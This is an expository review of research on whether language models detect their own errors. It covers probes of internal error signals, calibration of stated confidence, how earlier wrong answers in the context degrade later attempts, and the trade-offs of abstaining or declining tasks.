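To detect its own error, a model needs information that it did not use to choose the answer. Psychologists distinguish two accounts of where confidence comes from. On a first-order account, it comes from the same signal that selected the answer, so a model that always gives its most probable answer could never rate another answer higher. On a second-order account, a partly separate process evaluates the finished answer and can rate it as wrong. For example, someone who cannot recall a name may still recognise that the name they just said is wrong.

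The abstention experiments offer some support for the second account. In all four models, verbalized confidence helped predict abstention even after Kumaran and colleagues controlled for the option probabilities, although it was worse than those probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on errors. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions without written reasoning and stated its confidence. It was then shown each answer again, judged whether that answer was correct, and gave a second one. The first answers were right 75.5% of the time and the second answers 79.2%. Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones.

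By these rates, about 84% of the answers that Gemma rejected were wrong, which is above every break-even share in Theron's experiment. However, these were trivia answers rather than steps in a maths solution, and the check's precision falls when errors are rarer. If only one answer in ten were wrong, 64% of the rejected answers would be wrong, and the check would still miss two thirds of the errors.

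The probability that Gemma had assigned to its own words did not predict which of its wrong answers it would reject (AUROC 0.481), but its stated confidence did (0.737). Kumaran and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the activations at the line break just after the answer, which the network computes before it reaches the request for a check. The probe predicted Gemma's verdict on the wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.958. This figure measures how well the probe predicts the verdict, which was itself wrong for most of these answers.

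The signal at the line break can also cause error detection. Replacing the answer's tokens with uninformative averages almost eliminated Gemma's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone, in one layer, recovered about 74% of that ability. Removing only those activations made no difference, apparently because the last token of the answer carries the same information.

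The confidence Gemma states also depends on activations at the line break after its answer. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) copied those activations from a run with a low-confidence answer into a run with a high-confidence one, and Gemma then stated lower confidence. Copying between two high-confidence answers did not have this effect. Gemma seems to evaluate an answer as soon as it is complete, and to use that evaluation later if prompted to state its confidence.

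Gemma's revisions usually matched its verdicts. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of the wrong answers it had accepted. About a third of the changes produced a right answer. Neither Gemma's stated confidence nor the strength of its verdict predicted which changes would succeed. A probe predicted success modestly, with an AUROC of 0.614 for Gemma and 0.774 for Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models Theron tested.

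### Error signals in written reasoning

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for a hidden signal of error in written maths, where solutions are longer than trivia answers and models can make mistakes partway through, as Theron's did. A probe on the last token of each solution predicted whether the answer was wrong with an AUROC of 0.737 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.811 for Llama-3.1-8B, both also in Theron's study, and 0.852 for a small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek R1. Stated confidence, by contrast, was high for both wrong and right solutions, averaging 4.55 and 4.87 out of 5 respectively.

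Such a probe might be responding to a problem's difficulty rather than to errors, so Yuan and colleagues compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. The wrong ones still received higher error scores in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama, although the comparison was possible for only 13 problems with Qwen2.5-7B and 24 with Llama. The difference disappeared in the reasoning model, but that comparison also used very few problems.

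Theron had suggested three reasons for the flat percentages. The text already written may commit the model to continuing the same way, the model may be unable to judge the step, or the model may hold information about the error that does not affect the percentage it states. The probes make the third explanation more plausible for Qwen and Llama. They do not show that the models use this information, since a probe learns to extract it from solutions that someone has already marked.

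Attempts to use the error signal have mostly failed. Yuan and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B write 12 solutions to each problem and picked the one with the lowest error score. This gave the right answer 62% of the time, compared with 75% for a majority vote. Steering against the error direction gained at most 4 points. They did not try to train a model to act on the signal.

They also asked the 3-billion- and 7-billion-weight versions of Qwen to retry only the wrong answers, and accuracy rose by just 1 point. This seems to contradict Theron, but the tasks differed. The Qwen models retried after finishing a solution, and some of the problems were too hard for them, while Theron cut each solution at the first error and left out such problems. Knowing where an error is may help much more than knowing only that there is one.

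Probes have been poor at finding where a solution goes wrong. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights as they wrote long solutions to hard maths problems. The researchers restarted each wrong solution from many intermediate points and counted how often the model still reached the right answer. In more than half of the wrong solutions, the model was unable to reach the right answer from the start. In others, a single step ruined a solution that the model could still have completed correctly. In the rest, the model could still reach the right answer right up to the end.

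A probe predicted whether the final answer was right with an AUROC of 0.81, but a classifier that used only features of the text, such as sentence length and the frequency of backtracking, reached 0.77 to 0.78. In the larger model, the probe gave at least a 50% chance of being right to 81% of the solutions that a single step had ruined. No single probe located that step better than a rule that always guessed a late step, based only on the solution's length. A developer who wanted to insert doubt at the right point would need a more accurate method than these probes.

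### The value axis

A reasoning model often writes "wait" and tries another approach, which shows that it has some control over how it proceeds. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a signal behind this behavior by searching Qwen3-8B for an internal estimate of whether its current approach would succeed, similar to the values that a Q-learning agent keeps for its actions.

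Jiang and colleagues built the value axis from 300 artificial conversations about a guessing game. The player had to rewrite paragraphs to meet a hidden criterion, such as including a dash, and received +1 or −1 after each attempt. Once the player had found the criterion, the researchers compared the activations before and after the point in its next paragraph where the text met the criterion. The value axis is the average difference between the two. On 25 new criteria, the axis separated text before that point from text after it with an AUROC above 0.95.

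The axis was also informative outside the game, when Qwen3-8B made ten attempts at each of 455 problems from the AIME, a school mathematics competition. Solutions in which the model backtracked had lower values on the axis than the others, and the value dropped sharply just before the model changed its approach. The value also distinguished questions on which the model mostly affirmed its own answer from the rest, with an AUROC above 0.75.

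Steering Qwen3-8B along the axis changed its behaviour. Pushing the activations towards low value made the model backtrack in more of its solutions and predict less often that its answer would be right. Pushing them towards high value had the opposite effects. Jiang and colleagues give the size of these changes only in graphs.

A drop in value when a model backtracks is still different from a drop when it makes an error. Jiang and colleagues marked where phrases such as "Wait" and "Actually" appeared, not where the mathematics went wrong. In a test on 225 programming problems, the value was about 1.05 standard deviations higher for correct code than for code with its lines shuffled, but code with real bugs was harder to distinguish from correct code.

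Value can also rise for reasons unrelated to correctness. After models were trained to prefer an arbitrary word, they gave it the highest value among several options in 36% of trials, up from 21%. When they had to use the word in names in their programs, they wrote fewer comments, as they did when steered towards high value. The axis seems to reflect something like confidence, which can be misplaced.

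### Whether the results conflict

Model size does not explain why Theron found almost no monitoring while others found internal signals. In his experiment, Qwen2.5-7B stated 95.1% confidence when it made errors, yet Yuan and colleagues could predict wrong solutions from the same model's activations, and Kumaran and colleagues could predict successful corrections. Phi-4 has about twice as many weights as the other three models Theron tested, but its stated confidence was the least informative. His results provide little evidence about today's largest models, which are far bigger than any of these four.

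The timing of the self-evaluation may matter more. Theron's models wrote a percentage immediately after each step and then carried on, whereas Gemma judged a finished answer in a separate request. Theron did not show his models their own unfinished solutions in a fresh prompt and ask whether the last step was right. That test would help show whether they cannot judge the step at all or fail only while writing.

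Models also differ in whether they were trained to reason. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts on six sets of questions. The reasoning models' stated confidence was better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. On trivia questions, for example, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 8.4 percentage points for GLM-4 and 2.9 for GLM-Z1, its reasoning counterpart. GLM-Z1's AUROC was also higher, at 0.777 compared with 0.675, although the two models were almost equally accurate.

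Reasoning models' better calibration seems to come from their written working. Calibration improved steadily as the working went on, and it got worse when Yoon and colleagues removed the passages in which a model backtracked or explored alternatives. Ordinary models also became better calibrated when they saw examples of this slower style. Once a doubt is part of the text, the model can take it into account when it states its confidence. But Yoon and colleagues measured confidence in final answers, so their results do not show whether a reasoning model's confidence falls at the step where it goes wrong.

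Words of doubt are also an unreliable measure of confidence. In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) studied seven models, five of them reasoning models, and measured the probability each assigned to its chosen option after it finished reasoning. Confidence tended to be lower when the reasoning included phrases about checking for a mistake, but higher when it included some phrases with "wait" or "hmm". All seven models were overconfident. These findings need not contradict those of Yoon and colleagues, who measured models' stated confidence on different questions.

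Ozaki and colleagues then told the models to avoid the phrases that went with high confidence. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrank in six of the seven models, but telling the models to use those phrases also shrank it in five, so the extra instructions may have mattered more than the words. The counts of "wait" and similar words in the experiments by Theron and by Jiang and colleagues call for the same caution, because they show that a model is reconsidering but not how confident it is.

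## Experiments on language models: what a record of failure does to the next attempt

Theron inserted doubt while a model was partway through a solution. In a longer session, a model's earlier answers, including the wrong ones, stay in the context as it moves on to new questions or fresh attempts. A language model is trained to continue text in a likely way, and after a page of wrong answers the likely continuation may be another wrong answer. A person in that position might instead become warier.

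Much of what each experiment found depends on whether the model found out that it had failed and whether it could turn down the next task.

### A running sum with planted errors

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used a task so simple that most models almost never got the first step wrong. The prompt contained a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. It had to reply with the new total, without any written working. By turn 15, even the best of the seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models they tested first had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

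Long runs can fail even if a model's accuracy stays constant. At 99% per turn, half of all runs contain an error by turn 69, because 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.5. But accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by the change from the previous total, so an early mistake did not automatically make every later answer wrong. If the last total was 57 and the next word is worth 84, the right answer is 141. If the history shows a mistaken total of 60 instead, 144 counts as correct.

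Accuracy could fall because the context grows or because it fills up with errors. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's past answers to make a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone has some effect. Accuracy at the same turn fell further as the share of planted errors rose, which they call self-conditioning. The comparison isolates the effect of errors unusually well because the histories have the same length and differ only in their errors.

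Larger models handled long histories better, but not errors. Three models with more than 200 billion weights (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy also fell as the number of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is a downside of language models' ability to learn a task from a few examples in the context, since a history of wrong answers is also a set of examples. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) studies the same effect by placing a single "Yes" or "No" in the model's own earlier turn and measuring how far it shifts the answer to a different question.

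Asking the models to recheck their previous total before each new step did not solve the problem. It helped the Gemma 3 models at first, but the checks filled their context and accuracy collapsed sooner. Hiding the older turns worked better, but only because a running sum can be continued from the latest total alone. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures of agents on three more realistic benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of them resembled self-conditioning. They caution that judging whether a step in such a task was correct is subjective.

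### Why some reasoning models were immune

With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models were no longer affected by their earlier errors. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning rewards reasoning models for getting tasks right, which may weaken their tendency to continue a text in the most likely way. The software also deletes the thinking from earlier turns, so the model may work on each new turn more independently. They read the models' thinking and found that it did not refer back to the answers in earlier turns.

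These models did equally well after a history of errors and after a history of correct answers, apparently because they made little use of either. Their immunity to past errors is therefore not caution, since a cautious model would check more carefully or lower its confidence after a run of wrong totals.

Gemma 3 models that reasoned step by step without special training still got worse as the errors in their history increased, so writing out the steps does not by itself produce the same immunity. This test is harder to interpret because the experimenters had to invent flawed reasoning for each wrong answer.

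Reasoning models also seem vulnerable to their own earlier mistakes within a single long answer. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) examines answers made up of many small items that a program can check. In both reasoning and ordinary models, an item was less likely to be right when more of the earlier items were wrong. The pattern held for most tasks but was weaker for code. This evidence is less direct than evidence from experiments that edit the model's history, because a hard question can cause both early and later errors.

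### One wrong number in a counter

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested whether a model would correct a single planted error. Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, processed 400 records one at a time and began each answer with the number of records so far. Without the planted error, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps, and again made none when the test was repeated on a second computer.

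At around step 100, Serval changed the count in the model's latest answer to a number 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number, and its count was still 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. In a second set of 20 runs, a note before every later message gave the last valid count, and every run returned to the right number within two steps.

Under the scoring that Sinha and colleagues used, each step after the planted error would have counted as correct, because the model kept adding one. An error can therefore persist for a long time without lowering per-step accuracy. The model could use a correction when the note gave it the right number. Serval did not test whether the model would have looked for the mistake if told only that the count was wrong.

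Adding text to the context can also cause errors. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record, the model miscounted in all 20 runs. A list of the codes already processed, which the model needed for another part of the task, had the same effect. A harness that keeps reminding a model of its past mistakes could therefore cause new ones. In a later test with irrelevant text, the model miscounted in 15 of 20 runs without a reminder of the exact count, and in none with the reminder.

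### A second attempt at the same problem

In the running sum, the model answers a new question on each turn. But if a user asks for another attempt at the same problem, the context already contains a wrong answer to it, which the model can repeat.

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) inserted a wrong answer into conversations with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, either as the model's own earlier reply or as a suggestion from the user. Nobody pointed out the mistake. Performance dropped by 38% on problems about geometric shapes and by 40% on programming problems. The inserted answer was usually the mistake the model already made most often. In tests on smaller open models, showing the mistake five times instead of once lowered performance by at least another 14%.

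Gemini 2.5 Pro is a reasoning model, so the immunity that Sinha and colleagues found does not extend to every kind of error. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, give stronger evidence from 11 reasoning models. They showed each model one or two wrong solutions to a problem, told it to check each of them step by step, and asked for a correct solution. One task was the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. The table gives the percentage of right answers on 653 puzzles:

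| Model | No earlier solution | One wrong solution | Two wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 77.3 | 56.9 | 57.1 |
| Nemotron-32B | 79.5 | 56.7 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 78.5 | 43.4 | 25.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.3 | 32.9 | 23.3 |

Cheng and colleagues kept only problems on which strong open models sometimes failed, so the drop across all problems would probably be smaller. The most capable models they tested were also much less affected. On competition mathematics, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost at most about 6 percentage points after one wrong solution, and nothing on some sets.

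On the running sum, Qwen3 did not need to consult its earlier totals, and errors in them did not affect it. Cheng and colleagues put a complete wrong solution to the current problem into the prompt and told the model to examine it, which may explain why the results differ. The wrong solutions often came from other models, so this effect does not require the model to have made the mistake itself.

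The models' new solutions resembled failed attempts in their steps as well as their final answers. Cheng and colleagues represented solutions to the Game of 24 as trees of arithmetic operations and counted the changes needed to turn one tree into another. Solutions written after a wrong attempt were closer to that attempt than solutions written from scratch were. The influence can also build up over repeated revisions. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the worst-affected models, became less accurate as it kept revising its own answer, whereas taking a majority vote among independent attempts steadily improved its accuracy.

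### When the record says that the attempt failed

In most of these experiments, the model was not told that the earlier answer was wrong. Cheng and colleagues changed the prompt to state that the solution was incorrect and to warn against copying its answer. Accuracy was still much lower than when the prompt contained no earlier solution, on every benchmark they report except a test of general knowledge.

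When the two Nemotron models had themselves correctly judged the solution to be wrong, they recovered much of their accuracy and sometimes did better than they had from scratch. GPT-OSS-20B did not. On one set of 21 competition problems, it was right 58.6% of the time from scratch but only 33.9% of the time after correctly rejecting a wrong solution. The two figures cover somewhat different mixes of problems, since the model did not reject every wrong solution, but the gap suggests that it could recognize an error without effectively controlling how that error affected its next attempt.

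Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured how recording a failed tool call affects the probability that a language model repeats it. When an agent calls a tool incorrectly, its harness usually adds the call and an error message to the context. Gumaan compared the probability of writing the same call before the attempt and after the recorded failure, in six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion weights. Among four possible calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54, although the record is meant to lower it.

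To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with an acknowledgement that did not mention success or failure. Most of the increase remained. The presence of the call's exact text accounted for 83% of the effect, and the information that the call had failed made little difference. When the models had to repair a faulty program, the error message did make them slightly less likely to write the same code again, but the presence of the earlier code raised that likelihood by much more.

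An instruction not to repeat the call did not help either. Replacing the call with a short description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect. Deleting the failed attempt and starting again was the worst option, making exact repetition 2.6 times as common. The model then had the same context as before the mistake, and it made the same call because it always chose the most likely continuation. Hiding old turns had worked in the running-sum task because the next question was always new.

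Gumaan's models are tiny by current standards, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the models that run today's agents. The order of the remedies still suggests that a harness should record a failure by describing the problem without reproducing the failed action.

### Nine contracts at a dollar each

None of these models could decline to answer, so they could not show one of the main forms of caution. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave models that choice in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*

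Researchers first asked models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python programming tasks before trying it. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve. More capable Claude models tended to be less overconfident, but the other two families showed no such trend.

In the main experiment, each model acted as a contractor and received nine offers in a row. Each offer described a programming task that paid $1 for a correct program and cost $1 for an incorrect one. The model estimated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the program and received the result, pass or fail. All of this stayed in the context for the next offer.

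Barkan and colleagues built the offers from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. They used each of the 2⁹ = 512 possible orders of nine offers of these two types once, so half of the offers at every position were solvable, whatever had come before. Because a success earns as much as a failure loses, a model should accept an offer only if its chance of success is above 50%. Accepting everything and declining everything both earn nothing on average, while a model that judged its own ability perfectly would earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

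Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted far more than half of the contracts at first, but by the fifth offer its acceptance rate had fallen to about 50%, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting almost everything and earned close to nothing. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable, but many of the remaining models learned little. General ability predicted performance only roughly, since Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

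All models still predicted success on more than half of the tasks at the end. That alone is not unreasonable, because eight outcomes are too few to erase a firm prior belief. A system that starts at Beta(8, 2), with a mean of 0.80, and then sees four successes and four failures should arrive at 12/18, or 0.67. That is a noticeable drop, but GPT-4.1's average estimate hardly moved.

### Why profits rose without better discrimination

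The models that earned more did so because they accepted fewer contracts. They had not become much better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's AUROC did not improve over the nine offers, and the other successful models' AUROC improved only slightly.

Let s be the share of solvable contracts that a model accepts and u the share of unsolvable ones. As half of the offers are of each type, the average profit per offer in dollars is

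(s − u)/2.

Suppose a model accepts 99% of the solvable contracts and 94% of the unsolvable ones, and earns 2.5 cents per offer. If it raises its standard until it accepts 65% and 35%, it earns 15 cents. Both pairs of rates are possible with the same AUROC of about 0.71, if the model's confidence follows a bell curve of the same width for each type of task. The model could already tell the tasks apart to some extent, but this made little difference while it accepted almost every task. If it had turned down half of all offers at random, both acceptance rates would have halved, and so would its profit.

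Acceptance fell much more than stated confidence did. To explain this, Barkan and colleagues estimated how much each model seemed to value its winnings. For each level of profit so far, they found the stated confidence at which the model switched from declining to accepting. A model that has earned nothing yet and accepts only at 80% confidence or more treats a lost dollar as four times as important as a gained one, since the threshold formula c/(b + c) gives 4/(1 + 4) = 0.8.

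All the models were risk-averse in this sense, and their decisions followed such thresholds closely. A small drop in confidence could therefore push many tasks below them. But if a model's stated confidence is inflated, requiring 80% may simply correct for the inflation, and the model need not weigh losses more heavily than gains. Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that stated confidence may differ from whatever guides the decision.

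Losses did not clearly make the models more averse to risk. In most models, risk aversion was roughly constant until they had lost $2 and was lower after larger losses, a pattern also found in people who gamble to win back their money. The lower acceptance rates therefore seem to come mainly from the models' lower estimates of success, since they already required a high chance of success to accept.

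It is also unclear how much of the change was a reaction to failure. The instructions said that accepting a contract and failing meant "you were overconfident and should be more judicious", so the models did not have to infer this from their results. They were also reminded to reflect on past results before each new offer. Barkan and colleagues mostly report averages for the first and ninth offers, which mix the effect of failures with the effects of a longer context and more reminders. Because they used every order of tasks, one could instead compare decisions at the same position after mostly failed and after mostly successful contracts.

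The choice of tasks also limits the result. Barkan and colleagues left out the 676 tasks that some models solved and others failed, which are probably the hardest to decide on. They also switched off reasoning, because a reasoning model could have solved each task in its thinking before estimating its chances.

### Growing more confident during a long task

The Sonnet models that learned to decline contracts behaved differently on a single long task. In a third experiment, Barkan and colleagues used 499 problems from SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent has to fix a reported bug in a real software project. The agent could use its tools up to 70 times, and after each use it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. The researchers told it that accurate estimates mattered more than success.

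All ten models were overconfident. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Rising confidence can be justified on a particular task, for example when the agent finds the faulty line. But across many tasks, a well-calibrated forecaster's average estimate should not drift, because encouraging evidence on some tasks offsets discouraging evidence on others. If the average starts too high, new evidence should bring it down.

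The Sonnet models at first got better at discriminating between tasks they would solve and tasks they would fail, but later became worse at it than when they started. Their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they went on to solve, then rose gradually on the tasks they went on to fail, which narrowed the gap between the two. Most of the OpenAI models became better at discriminating as they worked. Reasoning models were no better than the others on either measure, which surprised Barkan and colleagues.

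During these tasks an agent may see a command fail or a test break, but nobody tells it that its solution is wrong, and it has no contract to decline. Each step also adds to a record of effort, which can look like progress even when the agent is no closer to a solution. Several Sonnet models were much better at telling success from failure when asked about the finished solution, so the timing of the question matters, as it seems to within a single answer.

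### Looking back on a test that nobody marked

Trent Cash and colleagues compared people and chatbots in a similar situation in 2025. In *The overconfidence of LLMs*, a Psychonomic Society interview about the study, Cash explains that participants usually tried a few practice questions and predicted how many they would get right. They then answered the questions, stated their confidence in each answer, and estimated how many they had got right. Nobody told them the results in between. The tasks included trivia, predictions of football games and Academy Awards, and a version of Pictionary in which participants identified 20 hand-drawn sketches.

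People and chatbots were about equally overconfident beforehand, but people tended to correct their estimates afterwards. In *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Bittel quotes Cash's example of someone who predicts 18 right answers, gets 15, and afterwards guesses 16. The chatbots' estimates generally did not improve. In the most extreme case, Google's Gemini predicted it would identify an average of 10.03 sketches, identified 0.93, and afterwards estimated it had identified 14.40.

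Daniel Oppenheimer, one of Cash's co-authors, suggests that people can tell from experience whether a question felt easy or hard, and that the chatbots lack this cue. Gemini's context did contain its own answers and the confidence it had stated in each. If it based its final estimate on these, the estimate would reflect how sure its answers sounded. The study did not test this explanation.

Gemini did much worse on the sketches than the other systems. ChatGPT-4 identified 12.5 of the 20, about as many as people did. Claude Sonnet tended to be less overconfident than its competitors. The experiments ran over two years and ended in 2025, so the exact figures describe systems that have since been replaced.

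### Confidence that rises under criticism

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models debate public policy in pairs, with three rounds per debate. After each speech, the model privately bet between 0 and 100 on its chance of winning. From the second round on, it had also read its opponent's earlier speeches, which gave it reasons to doubt that it would win.

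The average bet was 72.9 after the first round and 83.3 after the third. It should have been about 50, because only one side can win and the two bets should therefore add up to about 100. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended with a bet of at least 75. The quality of the arguments cannot explain this, because whatever strengthens one side's case weakens the other's.

Prasad and Nguyen then had each model debate a copy of itself. When the prompt said only that the opponent was equally capable, the average bet rose from 64.1 to 75.2. When it stated that the chance of winning was exactly 50%, the average bet began at 50.0 but still rose to 57.1, with most of the increase between the first and second rounds. Stating the odds reduced the overconfidence but did not stop the bets from rising.

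The format may have contributed to the models' high initial confidence. Each model bet after writing its own speech but before seeing the opponent's speech for that round. It had therefore seen one of its own speeches and none of the opponent's in the first round, two and one in the second, and three and two in the third. The missing speech is a poor explanation for the rise in confidence, because each model's view of the debate became more balanced as its confidence rose. The models also had to defend their assigned side, and no judge gave them feedback between rounds.

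Criticism can improve models' answers when they are free to revise them. In *CRAwDAD*, Vamosi (2026) paired two reasoning models on 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. One answered and the other looked for flaws. If they disagreed, the first could defend its answer or revise it. Accuracy rose from 78.0% to 87.5% for a model derived from DeepSeek R1 and from 84.2% to 89.4% for Qwen3. These figures measure correction, so they do not show whether either model became more cautious on the next question. In the policy debates, by contrast, confidence rose despite counter-arguments.

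### Being told, and being able to decline

The models most clearly became more cautious with the contracts, where they were told whether each attempt had succeeded and then had to decide whether to risk another. In the running sum, the coding tasks, the sketches and the policy debates, they got no such feedback and only had to continue or make an estimate. Their main evidence about how they were doing was then their own earlier answers and arguments, which were written as though they were right.

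A verdict alone is not enough to make a model more cautious. GPT-4.1 received the same verdicts as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and kept accepting contracts, while GPT-OSS-20B was drawn towards solutions that it had judged to be wrong. When a model has to produce another attempt, the failed one serves as both a warning and an example to imitate, and in Gumaan's small models the example had far more influence. Copying has less influence when the model has to accept or decline, because that decision is a different kind of output from the failed attempt. Even with a choice of this kind, models do not always become more cautious. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, most agents kept searching with a tool that they had labelled useless.

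The contracts differed from the other experiments in a third way, because the instructions also urged the models to learn from failure. Nobody has yet varied the three elements separately on the same tasks. One could offer the same nine contracts without verdicts, with verdicts but no advice, or with verdicts but no right to decline, and record stated confidence each time. If confidence fell only with the advice, the models would be following an instruction to be careful and would have learned little from the failures themselves.

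## Experiments on the cost of caution: declining more often and thinking longer

A system that declines more often loses some right answers it would have given. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, earned more from its programming contracts once it declined more of them, but it also turned down some that it could have completed. Thinking longer takes more time and money, and it sometimes leads a system to replace a right answer with a wrong one. In most experiments on these drawbacks, researchers use a threshold, an instruction or a setting to make the model more cautious, without a preceding error, and measure how its results change.

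### The reject option

Engineers use the term "reject option" for a system's freedom to decline. C. K. Chow analysed it in 1957 for machines that read printed characters and could leave unclear ones to a person. The machine should reject a character when the probability of its most likely reading falls below a fixed threshold. If the probabilities are accurate, no other rule makes fewer errors at the same rejection rate.

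In 1970 Chow worked out how errors and rejections trade off as the confidence threshold moves. At a threshold of 80%, the system misreads about 20% of the characters just above it, so rejecting 100 more of them would prevent about 20 errors but also discard about 80 correct readings. At a threshold of 95%, preventing another 20 errors would mean discarding about 380 correct readings.

A risk–coverage curve shows this trade-off by plotting the error rate among answered questions against the share of questions answered. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, give five points on such a curve for Qwen2.5-7B on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. They measured the model's uncertainty by sampling ten answers to each question and checking how much their meanings varied. The last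 two columns follow from the first two:

| Questions answered | Errors among answers | Right answers lost per 100 questions | Wrong answers avoided per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 97.0% | 19.2% | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 88.2% | 14.2% | 3.2 | 8.6 |
| 76.6% | 9.2% | 9.3 | 14.1 |
| 57.2% | 4.3% | 24.2 | 18.6 |

The first answers withheld are mostly wrong. In the last step, which lowers the share of questions answered from 76.6% to 57.2%, about three quarters of the newly withheld answers would have been right. By the act-or-decline threshold, that step is worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about three times the benefit of a right one. If the two count equally, the best of these five settings is the one that answers 88.2% of the questions.

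### Why the gain depends on discrimination

Declining raises accuracy only if the system withholds a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones. Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *Pause and Reflect*, give the exact relation. Let p be the accuracy when the system answers everything, R the share of its right answers that it keeps, and W the share of its wrong answers that it keeps. Declining then raises accuracy among the answered questions by

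p(1 − p)(R − W) / (share of questions answered).

Suppose p is 70% and the system keeps 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. It answers 68% of the questions, and its accuracy rises by 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.4/0.68, or about 12 points, to 82%. If it instead keeps 60% of both, it leaves 40% of the questions unanswered and its accuracy stays at 70%. R − W is Cacioli's withdraw delta. A system gains little when it is almost always right or almost always wrong, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero.

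Many measures of uncertainty separate right answers from wrong ones too poorly for declining to help much. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared eight existing measures on Gemma 3 4B in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, their AUROCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.56, close to chance. A new measure, trained on answers already marked right or wrong, reached 0.71. It tracks how much the layers thought to store factual knowledge change the model's internal state while the model writes the answer.

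### Declining with a guaranteed error rate

Gu and colleagues have a model solve each problem 16 times, then count each solution as a vote for its answer, giving more weight to solutions that a second model rates highly. The winning answer's share of the vote serves as its confidence, and the system declines to answer if this share is below a threshold. Developers can set the threshold from data with a method related to split conformal prediction.

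The threshold is chosen using 200 problems with known answers. For a target of 5%, it is the lowest threshold at which the system answers at most 9 of them wrongly. The limit is 9 because the next, unseen problem is counted in advance as an error, and (9 + 1)/201 is just under 5%. If the new problem is exchangeable with the 200, the chance that the system answers it wrongly is at most 5%.

| Problems | Model | Accuracy when answering everything | Share answered at the 5% target | Accuracy among answers |
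|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest competition maths | Qwen3-8B | 53.4% | 45% | 90.2% |
| Competition maths | Qwen3-1.7B | 72.0% | 63% | 92.3% |
| Competition maths | Qwen3-14B | 86.8% | 77% | 93.5% |
| School maths | Qwen3-14B | 88.3% | 86% | 94.6% |

To meet the same guarantee, the system had to decline far more problems on some sets than on others. On the hardest set, it left 55 of every 100 problems unanswered, and it would have got about 42 of those wrong and 13 right. On school maths, it left 14 of every 100 unanswered, and it would have got about half of those right.

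This guarantee applies to wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declined, so the error rate among the questions it answered can be higher. With a target of 10%, the system answered 55% of the hardest problems, and 16.8% of those answers were wrong.

Dong and Shinnou instead limit the error rate among the questions the model answers. Their method estimates that rate at each possible threshold, adds a margin for chance, and picks the threshold that answers the most questions while staying within the target. For Vicuna-7B, which got 41% of the CommonsenseQA questions wrong, no threshold met a 5% target in any of the 100 random splits of the data. The method's formal guarantee requires a wider margin when it tries many thresholds. The experiments did not widen the margin, so the figures for Qwen2.5-7B show what the method achieved in practice but are not covered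 by the guarantee.

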